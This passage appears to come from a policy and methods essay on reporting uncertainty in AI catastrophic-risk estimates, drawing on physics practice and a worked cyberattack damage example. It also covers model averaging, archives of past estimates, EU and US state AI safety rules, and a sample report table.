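This test is modeled on scale variation, where the result depends on an arbitrary choice only because the calculation is incomplete. As with scale variation, a small shift would not show that the estimate is right, because both versions of the harm model leave out the same pathways. The test also takes expert time, and the published cyberattack study already needed 50 answers from each expert for one scenario. Experts who remember their first answers may just repeat them.

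### Refining the risk model and keeping score

Now let attackers retry each step once. The chance of passing a step rises from 50 to 75 percent, and the damage becomes

100 × 0.75⁵ × $10m = $237m

This is three times the top of the $10m to $78m range. The team should publish the new figure beside the old range and record a miss. Physicists learned from this kind of comparison that the NNLO range for Drell–Yan production was too narrow.

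Even ten such comparisons would be informative. If a team's ranges have 90 percent coverage, at least eight of the ten will contain the refined result about 93 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent of the time if coverage is 50 percent. These figures assume that the comparisons are independent. Adding retries to three similar scenarios is closer to one test than to three, as with the W and Z bosons in the physics survey.

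The main difficulty is that a team needs the discipline to fix its range before it refines the risk model. It could also pad its record with refinements too small to move the estimate out of that range, so someone outside the team should choose at least some of them. As in physics, a refined estimate that stays within the range should count for less than one that falls outside it.

### Suspected flaws that several estimates share

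A single skill might decide all five steps. Attackers who have it would pass every step and the rest would fail, so half of all attempts would succeed and cause $500m of damage. If the team gives this possibility a 20 percent chance, the expected damage is

0.8 × $31m + 0.2 × $500m = $125m

This is also outside the range. Even a 10 percent chance would bring the result to the top of the range. The flaw is plausible because most current risk models ignore such links between steps.

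The 20 percent probability of the flaw should be one parameter, shared by every risk model in which the same doubt arises. For example, a company might have three scenarios built like this one, with total damage of $1.5 billion if all three have the flaw. The probability of that is 0.8 percent if the flaw occurs independently in each scenario, but 20 percent if either all three have it or none do. The average total is $375 million in both cases, so a report that gave only the average would not show this difference.

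Theory nuisance parameters support this practice, because two predictions that lack the same coefficient share its parameter. However, physicists know the form of the missing term, whereas the assumption that "one skill decides everything" oversimplifies how attackers differ. Records from hired testers could improve on that assumption by showing whether people who pass one step usually pass the next. The number of parameters also grows quickly, and Jackson and colleagues warn that a parameter for dependence can be so uncertain that it defeats the purpose of adding it. A team should therefore reserve this treatment for the few flaws that could change its answer.

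### Rival risk models, and whether to average them

In their September 2026 workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues report growing agreement among 22 experts that the field needs several risk models rather than one. They give two reasons. A risk model that shows whether an AI system has crossed a threshold needs a different design from one that shows which safeguard works best. Risk models with different assumptions can also be checked against one another, since agreement raises confidence and disagreement shows which assumptions matter most.

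The paper also suggests that averaging forecasts from different models may be the most defensible way to use them. It cites climate science and the study of epidemics, where researchers use Bayesian model averaging. This method weights each forecast by the probability, given past data, that its model is the best. In weather forecasting, it has produced well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the raw collection of forecasts.

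Suppose a second team ignores the steps and uses insurance claims to estimate 15 successful attacks a year, and so $150m of damage. The average of the two results is $91m, which is the right expected damage if both risk models are equally likely to be correct. If a regulator's limit is $100m, the average is below the limit, although the second model's estimate is 50 percent over it. But the average exceeds the limit once the second model gets more than 58 percent of the weight, and nobody could justify giving it 50 percent rather than 60.

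Weather forecasters can adjust the weights they give different models by checking each forecast against the weather that follows. If two models start with equal weights, one gives rain an 80 percent chance and the other 20 percent, and it rains, their weights become 80 and 20 percent after a single day. Modellers of AI catastrophes lack such outcomes to check against, so their weights would stay where they first set them.

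Shared errors are a deeper problem, and climate and epidemic models have them too. Climate modelling centres borrow from one another, as when Norwegian and Australian modellers built their models partly from American and British code. All climate models also have to approximate clouds, because many clouds are smaller than the models' grid cells. Epidemic models often start from the same case counts, so they can all underestimate an outbreak when fewer people get tested.

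Averaging does little to reduce shared errors, as with the forecasts from four related language models. Shared errors also make the results look more precise than they are. If ten risk models have errors of typical size σ, with a correlation of 0.6 between them, their average is off by about 0.8σ. But the ten results scatter around that average by only about 0.63σ, because the shared part of the error shifts them all by the same amount.

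Showing every result lets readers see how each assumption affects the answer, which an average hides. Neither method reveals an error that all the results share. The better practice is to print each result and include an average only with its weights. The muon specialists did something similar when they declined to average experiments that conflicted too much.

A second team needs its own money and experts, and workshop participants already thought risk modelling was under-resourced. The teams should also run both risk models once on the same inputs, as the groups that fit the proton did, to find out which differences come from model structure.

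### The chance that the analysis is wrong

None of these steps covers a flaw that nobody suspects. The workshop's view is that many current estimates are lower bounds, because modellers can study only a few of the possible scenarios. Jackson and colleagues add that no objective test shows when a set of scenarios is large enough, and that even the scenarios for cyberattacks are incomplete.

Some estimates are not even lower bounds. Leaving out a defence, as the cyberattack modellers did with defenders' responses, makes an estimate too high. A team that calls its estimate a lower bound has to check for omissions that make it too high as well as those that make it too low.

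A report should therefore state a weight for the possibility that the analysis is seriously wrong, as Ord and colleagues proposed after studying collider safety. With a weight of 10 percent, the expected damage in the example is

0.9 × $31m + 0.1 × D

where D is the damage if the analysis is wrong. Nobody knows D, but the team can work out how large it would have to be to change the decision. For a limit of $100m, the answer is about $720m. Since 100 attempts could cause at most $1 billion if they all succeeded, a flaw would have to make most attempts succeed, make each success costlier or reveal many more attempts. Readers can judge for themselves how plausible that is.

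The weight is a guess, and teams might copy the same figure from report to report. The record of refinements constrains the guess somewhat, because a team whose ranges have missed two refinements out of ten would struggle to defend a weight of 1 percent. The weight matters far more for rare disasters, as in the collider case, than it does in this example.

### A budget and an archive

The 2016 Higgs prediction gave a separate allowance for each source of error, so physicists could later see which allowances had been too large and which too small, which they could not have learned from a single total.

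An itemised budget also shows where more work would help. Tackmann makes this argument for theory nuisance parameters, which let physicists see in advance how much a difficult calculation would reduce the uncertainty. In the attack example, retries add $206m to the main estimate, the shared skill adds $94m and merging two steps adds $19m, so the team should investigate retries first.

We cannot simply sum these amounts. Adding the first two to the main estimate gives $331m, but running the risk model with both changes gives $290m, because a retry does not help an attacker who lacks the one skill that matters. The report should include the combined run as well as the separate items. Even then, readers may assume that a long list is complete.

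Publishing the details of a risk model might also help attackers. Workshop participants favoured sharing general findings widely and keeping sensitive details for trusted technical bodies. They thought a model's structure is often both more useful to others and less sensitive than its exact numbers. That suits this purpose well, because outsiders most need to check the structure.

Finally, the team should archive a dated copy of the estimate with its inputs, code and assumptions. The AI 2027 forecast shows the benefit, because outsiders could rerun the simulation and find its weaknesses.

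Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the evidence and confidence behind each assumption, and revising the risk model when the evidence changes, not only on a fixed schedule. A much more capable AI system or a newly documented attack campaign would be a reason to revise. Researchers can score parts of the archive long before any catastrophe. For example, controlled studies that give novice hackers full access to an AI system measure some of the same quantities that experts estimate.

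An archive takes staff to maintain, and it preserves mistakes that a court might later read. Some workshop participants wanted legal protection for organisations that disclose risk scenarios in good faith. Without that protection, a company's lawyers may well advise against keeping an archive.

### What laws and codes require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to asking for such a report. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign must estimate when they will reach the next tier of risk and explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate. They may give the date as a range or a probability distribution.

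Signatories must also leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for uncertainty in the risk assessment, and one of the Code's examples is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". This accuracy is close to coverage, and a company can judge it only if it has kept its old estimates. METR's example *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), based on the Code, also ties the margin to the level of uncertainty.

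Companies must describe the margin, the results of their risk modelling and the conditions under which their case for safety would no longer hold in their reports to the EU's AI Office. They can give the risk estimate as a single word, such as "moderate". A company could therefore follow the Code without publishing a range for any harm.

American state laws require less on this point. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and apply safeguards, according to Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Developers must also report assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). An earlier version of the bill, included in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required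 yearly independent audits from 2030, but the final law dropped this requirement.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results when they release a new frontier model. It does not prescribe a form for the results, and neither state requires a range or a list of what the assessment left out. New York forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that published a range it knew to be far too narrow might break this rule, though no court has ruled on the question.

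New York also requires developers to keep any redacted information for five years, which would preserve part of an archive. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act, which takes effect in January 2027. The department might be able to require uncertainty reporting without a new law.

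Both states define catastrophic risk by a single incident that harms more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A report written for these laws would need the probability of such an incident, which a range for average yearly damage does not give. In the worked example, no single attack comes near the threshold, however high the yearly total.

Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a compliance audit, but the law firm Hooper, Lundy & Bookman describes it as an evaluation of model risks, safety controls and mitigations.

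If the first description is right, an auditor could confirm that a company followed its own framework without assessing whether its risk estimates are sound. If the company wrote a refinement record and an archive into its framework, the auditor could check for them. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on keeping and publishing audit results, so outsiders may learn part of what the auditor finds.

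Touzet and colleagues outline a stricter arrangement in which regulators would require developers to build risk models that account for dependence, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set beforehand. None of the four regimes does all of this yet.

### Do wide ranges paralyse decisions?

How much the width of a range matters to a regulator depends on the limit. A regulator who asks for one number and receives results from $10m to $290m may feel worse off, but if the limit is $500m, every version in the example passes. Even combining retries, a possible shared skill and all steps at 60 percent gives $455m, so the regulator can approve without waiting for better estimates.

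If the limit is $100m, the $10m to $78m range is under it, but several alternatives exceed it. Reporting those extra results prevents a false assurance. The company can then find out whether attackers get second tries, or lock accounts after one failure so that the question no longer matters. Nuclear regulators similarly look for the assumptions that could change a decision.

Narrow ranges also have drawbacks. Tackmann describes how physicists who do not trust a theory uncertainty design measurements to depend on it as little as possible, and so lose experimental precision. Decisions also need not rest on estimates alone. Touzet and colleagues studied five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that each combines probability estimates with fixed requirements for unacceptable events.

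The objection still has some force where no limit exists and the range spans a factor of hundreds. Jackson and colleagues suggest that risk models can still be useful if they agree on which safeguard is best, even when they disagree about the damage. This is sensible, but the models may not agree on the safeguard either. In the basic version of the example, halving the number of attempts is better, because it saves $16m a year and blocking retries saves nothing. In the version with retries, blocking them is better, because it saves $206m a year and halving the attempts saves $119m.

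### Do several risk models let people pick the convenient one?

If a team publishes all its results, a company could still quote only the $31m and a campaigner only the $237m, but the selective quotation would be easier to expose. A team that publishes only one risk model has also made a choice, and readers cannot see the alternatives it rejected.

Before it sees any results, the team should write down which alternatives it will run and which result it will compare with the limit. The top-quark fits show why, since the analysts chose one error pattern partly because it matched the data better. Each alternative should also have a stated reason, or anyone could widen the range with an absurd risk model. Workshop participants wanted outside evaluators to be able to challenge a developer's risk model, and thought that no organisation should both advise a developer and audit it.

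A central body could weigh the competing results, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate research. Jackson and colleagues caution that governments with an interest in low estimates have been able to put pressure on the panel's consensus process, and that its reports have tended to understate the pace of warming. AI companies would have similar reasons to push for low estimates, which is a reason to publish the individual results even where such a body exists.

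### A sample report

The table shows the example as a team might publish it, for a limit of $100m a year. The insurance claims and the record of past ranges are invented.

| Entry | Expected damage per year | Basis or status |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | $31m | 100 attempts, five steps at 50%, $10m per success |
| Uncertain inputs | $10m to $78m | All steps at 40%, or all at 60% |
| First two steps judged together | $50m | Experts answered 40%, not the implied 25% |
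| One retry per step | $237m | Refinement outside the earlier range, counted as a miss |
| One skill may decide every step | $125m | 20% chance, shared with the team's other risk models |
| Retries and shared skill together | $290m | Combined run |
| Second team's risk model | $150m | Insurance claims, 15 successes a year |
| Unlisted serious flaw | Unknown | 10% weight; would need to mean about $720m to push the main estimate over the limit |
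| Known omissions | Not estimated | Defenders' responses; attacks by AI agents acting alone |
| Past ranges | – | 8 of 10 contained the refined result |
| Comparison with the limit | $100m | Main estimate passes; retries, shared skill and the second team's result do not |
| Next step | – | Test whether attackers can retry; revise if a much more capable AI system appears |
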